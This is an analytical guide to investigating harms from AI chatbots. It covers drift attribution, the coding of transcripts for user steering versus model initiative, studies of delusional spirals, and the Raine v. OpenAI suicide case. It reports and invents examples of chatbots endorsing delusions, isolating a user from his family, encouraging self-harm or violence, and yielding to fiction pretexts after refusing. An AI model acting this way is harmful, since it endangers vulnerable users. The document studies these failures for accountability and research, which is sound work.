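This result depends on how the categories are drawn. Suppose "health" covers simple questions, which fail 0.5% of the time, and questions about combining medicines, which fail 3% of the time. In January, 20% of health questions were about combining medicines, so the health failure rate was 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%. In June, 40% were, so the rate was 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.5%. The health failure rate rose by half although the assistant answered each kind of question as well as before, and the whole 0.33-point rise came from the change in the mix of questions.

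Besides using finer categories, the engineers can replay January's health questions on June's system. If 1% of the replies still fail, users' health questions have become harder since January. If 1.5% now fail, something in the system changed. By the usual sample-size formula, distinguishing a 1% failure rate from 1.5% takes about 7,700 replies per version. The engineers should sample the questions directly from January's health conversations, since a random sample of all January traffic would need about 77,000 conversations to include 7,700 about health.

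### Methods for attributing a drop in performance

Statisticians have generalized this calculation to models that predict an outcome, such as whether a patient will die. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the Shapley value, which averages each shift's effect over all possible orders of applying the shifts. For the clinic, this is 0.23 points for the mix and 0.10 for the rate. To estimate the effect of one shift alone, the paper reweights the old data. In the clinic's case, each health conversation from January would count three times as much (30/10) and each everyday one 0.78 times as much (70/90).

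The method makes strong assumptions: the investigator already knows which variables cause which and has measured all of them, the shifts are independent of each other, and the old data contain every kind of case found in the new data. Zhang and colleagues show why the causal knowledge matters with a model that predicts one quantity from another. The model's error can grow by exactly the same amount whether the first quantity causes the second and its average moves, or the second causes the first and its average moves. The investigator can't tell from the performance data which happened.

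Their clinical example is a simulation. They trained a model on intensive-care patients in the Midwestern United States, after removing some of the older ones, and tested it on patients in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to the difference in age. When they added older Midwestern patients to the training data, the gap between the two regions shrank by 36.6%. The method therefore found a shift that the researchers had partly created, which is a fair test but an easier one than an unexplained failure.

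*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) avoids choosing an order by comparing failure rates on a shared population, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both periods. A kind of conversation with share p in January and q in June gets a weight proportional to pq/(p + q). For the clinic, the weights are 84% everyday and 16% health. On this shared mix, the worse health rate adds 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 points, and the change in mix accounts for the other 0.25.

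| Method | Points due to mix | Points due to rate |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Change the rate first | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Average over both orders | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Compare on a shared mix | 0.25 | 0.08 |

All four splits are correct and add up to 0.33, so readers need to know which method produced a figure such as "76% of the increase was due to users."

Cai and colleagues also divide the mix term into two parts because each needs a different repair. One part comes from a larger share of cases that were familiar but hard, which the developer can address by giving those cases more weight in training. The other comes from cases that were rare or absent before, for which the developer has to collect new examples. In their example, a model trained in West Virginia to predict employment had an accuracy of 70% there and 61% in Maryland. They caution that the boundary between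 the two parts is somewhat arbitrary.

Neither method was designed for chatbots, but the clinic could use the second because it works with any grouping of the inputs, including a topic label. Neither method can give a January failure rate for a topic nobody asked about in January. If patients start asking about a new weight-loss injection, the investigator can report how often those answers fail, but can't say whether they have got worse.

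### A national risk score

A risk score used by the US Veterans Health Administration stayed fixed while the population it scored changed. The score predicts which veterans will be hospitalised or die within 90 days, and staff treat the top tenth as high-risk. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the same formula to more than five million veterans a year. Of the veterans it flagged in 2016, 18.3% were later hospitalised or died, compared with 14.3% of those it flagged in 2020, when there were 18,288 more false alarms.

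They found that 19 inputs had shifted, mostly during the pandemic, including clinic visits, hospital stays and blood tests. To test whether these shifts caused the decline, they rebuilt the formula without those inputs, but the decline was no smaller.

A simpler explanation, based on their published rates, is that fewer veterans were hospitalised or died. The rate fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, while the formula remained about as good at identifying these cases, catching about 48% in both years. Since it always flags a tenth of the population, the share of flagged veterans who were hospitalised or died should have fallen from 18.2% to 14.4% (18.2% × 2.97/3.76), almost exactly as observed. There may not have been fewer sick veterans, though, because people avoided hospitals during the pandemic.

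### What is known about language models

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses real messages that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. Later messages tended to be longer and to give more explicit instructions about format. Seegmiller and Preum trained small open models on messages from one period, region or group of users, then compared their replies with those of copies trained on messages from the test setting. GPT-4o judged which reply was better.

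The "73% average loss" in their abstract is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the mismatched model lost, not a 73% drop in its ability. It lost 44% and won 37% when only time had passed, but lost about 88% and won 1% or 2% when the region or user group differed.

The size of the shift was a poor predictor of its effect. Two random samples of the messages scored 0.96 for similarity, while different user groups scored 0.61 and different periods scored 0.54. The user groups were slightly more alike than the periods, yet the losses between user groups were twice as high. The clinic can therefore use an alarm that detects changes in what people ask to decide when to measure its failure rates again, but not to predict those rates. The models were also small and narrowly trained, and losing a comparison is not the same as harming somebody, so the figures are weak evidence of how a large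 commercial assistant would perform.

### When the data changed and the users didn't

A fault in the product can look like a change in the users. If the clinic's prescription look-up fails and returns an empty list, the logs will seem to show a sudden increase in patients who take no medicines.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how badly an investigator can be misled by mistaking a system fault for a change in users. Their model predicted which customers of a music service would cancel. In one test they gave it more customers who rarely listened, and in another they broke the link to the listening records, so that half the customers appeared to have listened to nothing. They then estimated the model's accuracy by reweighting old data, as if the customers had changed.

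| What really changed | Error if one assumes no change in accuracy | Error of the reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Broken link to records | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Reweighting worked very well when the customers had changed, but was worse than doing nothing when the records were at fault. Errors are given in F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. The faults were simulated, but the lesson also applies to clinical AI. Leest and colleagues say that engineers can't tell from the data alone which happened, so they need records from the pipeline, such as whether each look-up found a match. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, uses missing inputs, late data and unavailable fields as signs of this kind of fault.

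An investigator who has both the old and new pipelines can measure the two effects separately. Ötles, Oh and colleagues did this in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) for a University of Michigan model that predicts which hospital patients will catch *C. difficile*, a gut infection. They had tested the model on tidy records from a research database, then ran it for a year on live data. Afterwards they extracted the same year's records again through the research database.

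| | 2019–20, research database | 2020–21, research database | 2020–21, live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of patients by risk (higher is better) | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Error in the predicted probabilities (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

Comparing the first two columns shows the effect of a new year of patients, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the live data. The live data accounted for all of the slight decline in the model's ranking of patients, while the new year accounted for nearly all of the increase in the error of its probabilities. In their summary, Ötles and colleagues attribute the gap primarily to the data pipeline. That is true only of the ranking, which declined by an amount small enough to be chance. They had live data only for the second year, so they could measure the two effects in only one order.

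### Complaints and denominators

Most investigations start from complaints, and the number of complaints depends on how many people use the system, how often it fails and what share of the people affected report it. If a clinic's assistant gives 1,900 harmful replies and 2% of the patients who get one complain, the clinic receives 38 complaints. If a newspaper article about the assistant then raises that share to 6%, the same number of harmful replies leads to 114 complaints.

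To check for this, the clinic should count complaints by the date of the conversation, because a news story often brings in complaints about old conversations. It should also see whether complaints about unrelated matters, such as slow replies, rose at the same time. The best check is to grade, by the same standard, a random sample of logged conversations from before and after the story, since that doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

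In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched off alerts from a widely used sepsis model after nurses reported too many of them. Their complaints prompted *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), which compared alerts from the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with those from the three weeks after. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, so the nurses were right. The share of patients with an alert rose much more, from 9% to 21%, because the number of patients had fallen by 35%.

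Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have set off alerts, the share would have risen to 953/6,634, or 14%, with no extra alerts. The other six points or so came from the 410 additional alerts. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts were correct, so their counts confirm the extra burden on nurses but do not show that the model had got worse.

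Outsiders usually don't know how many conversations took place, and nobody reports the ones that went well to the AI Incident Database. A journalist who finds twenty chatbot incidents this year and five last year can't tell whether the chatbot became more dangerous or four times as many people used it. The company has the usage data, so an investigator should ask it for the number of conversations of the relevant kind in each period. The clinic can easily estimate its own mix of conversations. Sorting 1,000 random ones from June would put the health share at 30%, give or take three percentage points.

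### Uses the developer didn't test

In its account of the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people were turning to ChatGPT for help with very private matters more often than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus at the time. It gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the harm came from the change in use and how much from the update. The two probably made each other worse, as in the clinic's example, because a model that validates people's anger does more damage when more of them bring it their quarrels.

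The clinic can look for such gaps by comparing a sample of recent conversations with its test set. The 2,000 test questions in its hazard log produced no harmful reply, but if none of them mentions the weight-loss injection, that result doesn't cover the patients now asking about it. The assistant can still be at fault when its use has changed. It was already failing on 1% of health questions in January, and the new patients only made those failures matter more.

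The product can also cause the change in use. The clinic's link on the prescription labels brought in the medicine questions, and a chatbot that becomes warmer may lead people to confide in it. The method of Zhang and colleagues requires the mix and the failure rate to shift independently. If an update changed both, some of the points the method assigns to the mix belong to the update. A company can measure this effect by releasing the update to randomly chosen users first. If those users bring up personal problems more often than users who still have the old version, the update caused the difference.

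## Telling user steering from model initiative in a transcript

When harm grows out of one long conversation, the company may say that the user steered the chatbot toward the harmful content, and the user's family may say that the chatbot led the user there. Both can usually find messages to support their view, so an investigator should code the transcript message by message before judging the conversation as a whole.

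### Coding each message

A user's message counts as steering if it introduces the harmful theme or takes it further than the previous message did. A reply counts as model initiative if it introduces or escalates harmful content that the user hadn't asked for. Many replies only give users what they requested, and the investigator can code those as following. Following is still a failure if the specification forbids the requested content.

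Deciding what the user asked for is the hard part. One check is to delete the doubtful sentence and see whether the reply still answers the message. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether it's odd that his neighbour always leaves home when he does. The chatbot could reply that they probably work similar hours. If it adds that the neighbour may be recording his movements, that addition is the model's initiative, because the reply answers his question without it.

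In an invented conversation of twelve messages, a man who sleeps badly asks a chatbot for advice (message 1) and gets some (2). He mentions the neighbour's car and wonders whether the neighbour is watching him (3). The chatbot replies that the neighbour is probably recording his movements and offers to keep a log (4). He sends two weeks of departure times (5). The chatbot says the times confirm the surveillance and that his employer may have arranged it (6). The man writes that his sister thinks both men simply start work at eight (7). The chatbot answers that she hasn't seen the evidence and that he should be careful what he tells her (8). He asks for a letter accusing the neighbour (9). The chatbot declines and suggests that he talk to someone he trusts (10). He says the letter is for a short story (11), and the chatbot writes it, using the neighbour's real name (12). The man posts the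 letter and stops speaking to his sister.

| Question | Answer | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who first raised the theme? | The man, by wondering whether the neighbour was watching him (3) | Steering |
| Who first made it specific? | The chatbot, by claiming that the neighbour was recording his movements (4) | Initiative |
| Who escalated it? | The chatbot brought in the employer (6), and the man asked for an accusing letter (9) | Both |
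| What did the model do when the user hesitated or withdrew? | It dismissed his sister's explanation and discouraged him from confiding in her (8) | Initiative |
| Did the user work around a refusal? | Yes, he called the letter fiction (11), and the chatbot wrote it (12) | Steering, then following |

The fourth question usually gives the clearest evidence against the model. At message 7 the man was moving away from the theme, so his steering can't explain the reply. The fifth gives the clearest evidence of steering, because he repeated a request that the chatbot had just refused. But a request for fiction isn't always a pretext, since some people begin by writing stories with a chatbot and come to believe them.

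### What 19 harmful transcripts show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. Some logs came through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them. Where the logs named the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

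ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree, because a new branch starts whenever the user edits a message or regenerates a reply. The researchers had to choose one branch to analyse. On a single branch, a user who regenerated a reply five times until the chatbot agreed would appear to have got agreement at once. The export can also contain hidden system and tool messages that influence the visible reply. An investigator should ask for the full export, since screenshots omit the other branches and the hidden messages.

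Moore and colleagues developed 28 codes, such as "the user expresses isolation" and "the chatbot endorses a delusion". A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. A message received the code if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes, including those about violence and self-harm. To check the results, three people labelled each of 560 messages. Gemini agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of them, a kappa of 0.566 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The people agreed with each other only slightly more (kappa 0.613). Gemini mostly erred by flagging too much. The human majority confirmed 183 of the 299 messages it flagged, or 61%.

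The best-known result is that most of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The share is more than 80% in the paper's introduction and more than 70% in a chart caption. Both figures overstate the danger, because the most common code in the category is positive affirmation. In a later test by much the same team, one example that received this code was a model congratulating a user on 30 days of sobriety.

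The finding about violence is more alarming and less certain. Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as a user's violent thoughts and confirmed 82 of 133. According to their chart, the chatbot encouraged violence after 33.3% of these disclosures and discouraged it after 16.7%. The text gives 17% for encouragement, which looks like the discouragement figure copied by mistake. The researchers did not check the chatbot's replies in the same way. In the validation sample, people confirmed only 3 of the 10 replies that Gemini had flagged as facilitating violence. Encouragement is probably easier to recognise right after a real threat, but the true share could be well below a third. Only two participants sent more than four of the 82 messages, so the figure may also largely describe a few people's chats.

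After the 69 confirmed messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%.

### Reading the order of events

In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. These figures don't establish that the user led. Both parties write romantic messages often once a conversation is romantic, so the rate after a user's message would be high even if the chatbot had begun the romance. To learn who started it, an investigator has to find the first romantic message in each conversation.

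The length results have a similar weakness. Moore and colleagues estimated how many messages remained in a conversation after each one, adjusting for how far through the conversation it came. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, and over 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. The researchers accept that these messages could either promote long use or result from it. It's also possible that people who were already attached to the chatbot both talked longer and drew out such replies.

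Their short summaries of each participant's log contain better clues about order, although a summary is no substitute for the log. Four of them fit the five questions unusually well:

| What happened | Likely code |
|---|---|
| The chatbot explained some physics wrongly, and the user came to believe that he or she could see into the future | Initiative |
| The user asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations | Steering, including a workaround |
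| The user brought articles that contradicted the belief, and the chatbot dismissed them and said that the user was in danger | Initiative after hesitation |
| The user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot supplied pseudoscience that the two then developed | Both |

The third case matters most for attribution, but the study doesn't establish how common it is. Gemini flagged 6,145 replies as dismissing counterevidence. None of the 20 messages that people used to check this code was an example of it, so the check doesn't validate that count.

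The sample also limits what the study can show about causes. All 19 people had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. If chatbots also flatter unharmed users in 80% of messages, that rate would not explain why these people came to harm. Researchers would need logs from similar people who used the same chatbots as heavily without harm. The sample may also contain too little user steering, since someone who deliberately pushed a chatbot past its safeguards is less likely to join a support group and donate their logs. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which discusses whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, says that nobody has yet established a causal link between chatbots and psychosis.

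### Giving the same history to other models

Fixed-history replay lets an investigator keep the real user's messages and change the model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) does this with 677 stretches of real conversation (589 of them distinct) from 18 people, each up to 20 messages long. The tested model writes one reply to each user message, and GPT-5.1 scores the reply for one of 16 behaviours. The researchers then discard the reply, so the next test continues from the original transcript.

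They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour, measured on stretches chosen for that behaviour.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
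| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 5.7 |

Given the same user messages, Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions about fifty times as often as GPT-5.4, so the users' words did not make endorsement inevitable. This kind of test can check a company's claim that "any chatbot would have gone along." A model that takes little initiative isn't necessarily safe, though. Qwen3.5-9B seldom endorsed a delusion, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies.

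Newer and larger models did not always do better. When one user reminded the chatbot of his promise to make it feel things, GPT-5.4 Mini answered that it had no feelings in the human sense, but the larger GPT-5.4 replied that the user had made it feel what it means to be reset.

All the tested models look better than the original chatbots on delusions and romance, but much of that improvement comes from how the researchers chose the stretches. They picked ones where the original replies were bad, and a second attempt at an unusually bad moment tends to be better. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, so the researchers' rerun of it gives a sense of the size of this effect. Across the four delusion codes together, the originals scored 86.2%, the GPT-4o rerun 50.3% and GPT-5.4 15.6%, so about half of GPT-5.4's apparent improvement appears when GPT-4o is run again. The researchers add that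 the original product may have used a system prompt, memories or a version of GPT-4o that the rerun did not. An investigator should compare each model with the rerun and treat the original figures as a record of what happened.

A more serious confound is that the histories contain an earlier chatbot's replies. By the end of a 20-message stretch, the tested model's input typically includes nine replies that it did not write but that appear as its own, many of them endorsing the delusion. Language models tend to continue the pattern in their input, so a high score may mean that the model is continuing behavior the earlier chatbot began. The researchers concede that a tested model might never reach that point in an ordinary conversation. The test measures whether a model recovers from a bad start, but not whether it would have made one itself. Recovery still matters to people whose chatbot is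 updated halfway through a conversation, as GPT-4o users' was in April 2025.

In a stretch that opens with a user's message, the first test contains no earlier replies from the old chatbot. Investigators could score those first tests separately and see how fast the rate climbs as the old chatbot's replies accumulate. This would reduce the confound but not remove it, because the first message may still refer to things the old chatbot wrote before the stretch began.

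### How length weakens safeguards

The same study measured the effect of also giving the model messages from before the stretch. With 350 more messages, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The extra messages might just have contained more bad examples to copy, so the researchers adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised the delusion codes by about 4 percentage points and the relationship codes by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. The researchers found no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm.

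These results also have a selection problem, because only long conversations can supply 350 earlier messages, and long conversations may differ from short ones in other ways. Even so, an investigator who pastes only the last few messages into the model, or a company that tests only short exchanges, will probably get safer replies than the user did.

A model can hold its position through a long conversation. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a test with simulated conversations, describes one in which the user's delusion about the chatbot grew steadily stronger. The model kept denying that it was the user's soulmate, and by turn 12 it was urging the user to call emergency services. Once it had offered help, it kept doing so. All the models did badly in another scenario, in which the user asked for help founding a commune or retreat that was really a cult. A disguised request can steer a model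 more effectively than persistence, so the fifth question in the coding scheme should cover pretexts that come before any refusal.

### Simulated users with fixed behaviour

Replaying a real transcript can't show what the model would have done with a different user. To find that out, investigators need to run the same simulated users, whose behaviour they control, against several models and versions. For the man with the suspicious neighbour, they could write instructions for three simulated users: one who never raises the idea of surveillance, one who raises it once and then doubts it, and one who pushes it throughout and tries a pretext after any refusal. The invented figures below give the share of conversations in which the chatbot tells the user that the surveillance is real.

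| Simulated user | Version in the incident | Previous version | Another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises the theme | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Raises it once, then doubts it | 30% | 4% | 3% |
| Pushes it throughout | 70% | 62% | 65% |

In the first row, the models almost never start this theme alone. In the second, the incident version revives a suspicion that the user was dropping, which the other two versions rarely do. In the third, a determined user gets the same result from nearly any model. If the real transcript resembles the second row, the version contributed heavily. If it resembles the third, an older version would probably have made little difference, although all three models may still fall short of the standard their makers should have met. By the usual sample-size formula, distinguishing 30% from 4% takes about 29 conversations per version, and distinguishing 70% from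 62% takes about 550.

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) describes the published experiment closest to the first row. The experiment used simulated users built from the posting histories of Reddit users. One group had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. The comparison group, matched on writing style and activity, had posted about topics such as cooking and engineering. A small GPT model wrote each simulated user's messages, imitating five of the person's real posts, and conversed for 34 turns with GPT-5 or a small Llama or Qwen model. A classifier scored how much the language resembled posts from the delusion-related forums. The scores rose during conversations with the first group and stayed level or fell with the second.

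These chatbots did not drift toward delusion with neutral users, at least within 34 turns. The rise in the first group is harder to interpret, because a model imitating a frightened person might grow more extreme whoever it talked to. In a further experiment, the researchers adjusted the chatbot's replies to the user's current score, and the rise shrank substantially. They changed only the chatbot's side, so its replies must have contributed to the rise.

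Models trained as assistants are also too cooperative and orderly when they simulate users, according to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which proposes training models specifically for that role. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises an earlier study of five models for using a less controlled script that adapted to the chatbot's replies. An adaptive script gives each model a slightly different user, but a fully fixed script soon stops fitting the replies, as recorded messages do. A reasonable compromise is to fix the user's aims and the points at which the user doubts or insists, and let the wording vary.

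Kirgis and colleagues showed that the tests should run on the product itself and on the version from the time of the incident.

### When steering and initiative feed each other

The two codes can't be strictly separated in a long conversation, because each message is partly an effect of the ones before it. The man asked for an accusing letter at message 9, which counts as steering under the scheme, but by then the chatbot had told him that the surveillance was real and that his sister couldn't judge it. The chatbot's claim at message 4 was itself a response to his worry at message 3.

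Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to measure this loop in the logs of the same 19 people. Their statistical model estimates how much a delusional message from one party raises the odds that later messages, from either party, will be delusional too. The effect fades with a half-life counted in turns taken by the party it acts on. Its strength is given in log-odds, so a value of 1.09 multiplies the odds by about three.

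| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average across all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later replies | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but this effect vanishes almost at once. The chatbot affects the user less strongly but for longer. On average, the largest effect is that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. The statistical model fitted the logs much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user.

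This is evidence about the order of events, but it doesn't prove what caused them. If the man had stopped sleeping, he might have written more delusional messages each night whatever the chatbot replied, and the chatbot's echoes would still have helped to predict his next message. Mehta and colleagues say that the decisive experiment, which would try to induce delusions in people, would be unethical. The chatbot's effect on itself also doesn't establish model initiative, because a chatbot that keeps up a mystical character for a thousand messages after the user asked for one at the start would produce the same figure. An investigator has to read the opening messages and any stored memory to tell the difference.

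The table also shows that a percentage means little unless the report states how it was calculated. If we count only the two influences that cross between the parties, the user accounts for 82% by initial strength (5.68 of 6.93) but 39% by the average across all messages (0.24 of 0.62). A company could quote the first figure and a family the second, both from the same logs.

In the invented conversation, the man sent three steering messages (3, 9 and 11) and the chatbot sent three that showed initiative (4, 6 and 8), so counting messages gives an even split. Suppose the investigator then replaces message 4 with a calm answer, and the simulated man drops the subject in nine of ten replays. Changing that one reply would have prevented 90% of the harm, and deleting the man's message 3 might have prevented all of it. The two figures can't be shares of a single total, for the same reason that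 the clinic's prompt and model could each account for most of its harmful replies.

A finding is more useful if it includes what would have happened if something specific had been different. For this conversation it might read: "The user raised the suspicion. The model was the first to state it as fact, and brought it up again after he doubted it. We reran the conversation from message 4 with a simulated user. With the previous version of the model, 3 of 40 runs ended in an accusing letter, compared with 22 of 40 with the version he used."

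## Assigning responsibility when the user steered the conversation

The patient who asked about ibuprofen was one cause of the dangerous answer, because the assistant would have written nothing without her question, but nobody would hold her responsible for it. Similarly, an investigator may be able to show that a calmer reply would have stopped the man from accusing his neighbour, and also that he got the letter only by calling it fiction. These findings would help establish who steered the conversation, but not who is responsible for the letter.

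Responsibility depends partly on whether the company could have foreseen that people would use the chatbot this way. It also depends on whether the user was less able than most people to protect himself, whether the company could tell, and who controlled the design. The man could have stopped typing, but only the company could change the model's training, the filters or what happens after a refusal. The lawsuits over ChatGPT raise all of these points.

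### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. (People in the United States who are thinking about suicide, or are worried about someone else, can call or text 988 at any hour. Many other countries have similar lines.) His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, says that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, confided in it later that autumn, and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March. It alleges that GPT-4o validated his suicidal thoughts, discussed methods with him and offered to help him write a farewell note. The family has not proved these allegations, and OpenAI denies responsibility.

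OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI also said that his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm, "in whole or in part".

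"In whole" is the stronger claim. A manufacturer has to design for misuse it can reasonably expect, such as people standing on chairs, but it may owe nothing if the misuse was unforeseeable and caused the harm. "In part" relies on comparative fault, under which the court reduces the damages by the injured person's share of the blame. If a jury put the loss at $1 million and the user's share at 30%, the company would pay $700,000. In California, claimants can recover something even when their share is more than half, and juries judge a child by what a reasonably careful child of the same age would have done.

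A jury can't simply adopt the effects an investigator measures by replay as its shares of fault, because the shares must add up to 100% and the measured effects don't have to.

### The misuse defence, step by step

OpenAI's public statements don't set the argument out in order. With the unstated first step supplied, it is roughly this:

1. The user chose the topic.
2. He broke the terms of use.
3. He evaded the safeguards.
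4. He was already at risk, and the chatbot repeatedly told him to get help.
5. Therefore he was responsible, wholly or partly.

The Raines' lawyers write that Adam brought his thoughts of suicide to ChatGPT, which helps OpenAI against any claim that the chatbot gave him the idea. But it does little to settle responsibility. A pupil who tells a school counsellor that he wants to die has also chosen the topic, and people still judge the counsellor by how she responds.

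The terms of use are a weaker reason to hold the user responsible than they look. PC Gamer reports that they require users to follow policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm". *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* also reports a clause against bypassing protective measures and a warning on OpenAI's FAQ page against relying on the chatbot's output without checking it. But banned conduct can still be foreseeable, since companies mostly ban what they expect people to do. The warning about checking output applies better to factual errors, such as a wrong date, than to a reply that agrees with someone's despair. Adam was also a minor, and California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act.

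The terms also cannot bind a victim who never used the product. Daily Journal (2026) describes two suits involving Stein-Erik Soelberg. The state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to his killing of his mother, and the federal case concerns whether it contributed to his suicide. OpenAI can argue misuse and comparative fault against his estate because he wrote the messages. His mother presumably wrote none of them, so OpenAI cannot accuse her of misuse, but a jury could still divide the blame between OpenAI and her son.

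The claim that Adam evaded the safeguards carries more weight. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI says that he repeatedly disguised his intentions. If the transcript shows a refusal, then a false purpose, then a harmful reply, the user steered the conversation at that point. An investigator would still have to check whether the disguise produced the reply. The Raines' lawyers say that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange, and in those cases there would have been no warning to evade. They also quote OpenAI's August 2025 statement that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows, which can happen without any deception by the user. If ChatGPT told him when refusing which purposes would be acceptable, it supplied the workaround.

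The investigator should also ask whether the user's innocent explanation was believable given everything the system had recorded. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of the user's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, and that ChatGPT's memory recorded his age. A person who had read those messages would hardly have believed an innocent explanation. Software that scores each message separately might have missed the risk, and it gave an image he uploaded on his last day a self-harm score of 0%. Detection is imperfect, but OpenAI also decided whether flags should accumulate over months, end a conversation or bring in a person.

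Both sides appear to agree that Adam was at risk before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI says he had shown significant risk factors for several years, and the complaint quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) cites OpenAI's filing as saying he told the chatbot that people he had turned to for help had ignored him. This history makes it harder to show that he would not have died without ChatGPT. Suicide usually has several causes, and an investigator can replay the chatbot's replies but cannot observe what he would have done without them.

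The history affects responsibility differently. If the clinic's assistant has information that a patient has weak kidneys and still calls ibuprofen safe, her condition is a reason to blame the clinic more. Similarly, a defendant in injury law is liable for the full injury even if the injured person was unusually vulnerable. The help messages are also hard to reconcile with the claim of unforeseeable use, because each one suggests that the system had detected a person in danger.

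OpenAI could certainly foresee that some users would be suicidal. It has estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which Hindustan Times, citing NPR, converts to over 1.35 million people. OpenAI published the estimate after Adam's death, but the problem can't have been new. Foreseeing what a particular user will do is harder. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That defence fits Raine less well if, as the family alleges, Adam told the chatbot directly what he planned.

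The misuse defence would be strongest for an adult who got past several refusals with a lie that nothing else in his history contradicted, especially if the same lie also worked on other companies' models. By the family's account, Adam's case has almost none of these features. OpenAI's account includes the refusals and the lies, but Adam was still 16.

### Why neither count settles who took the initiative

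According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam mentioned it 213 times, a ratio of six to one. A chatbot's messages are usually much longer than a user's. If Adam's messages averaged 20 words and ChatGPT's averaged 120, and both mentioned suicide equally often per word, the difference in length alone would produce the same ratio.

Telling someone to call a suicide helpline counts as a mention of suicide, and so does a refusal that names the subject. If each of 100 referrals used the word twice, they would account for 200 of the 1,275 mentions, or 16%. Two uses per referral is an invented figure, but anyone with the transcript could easily measure the real one.

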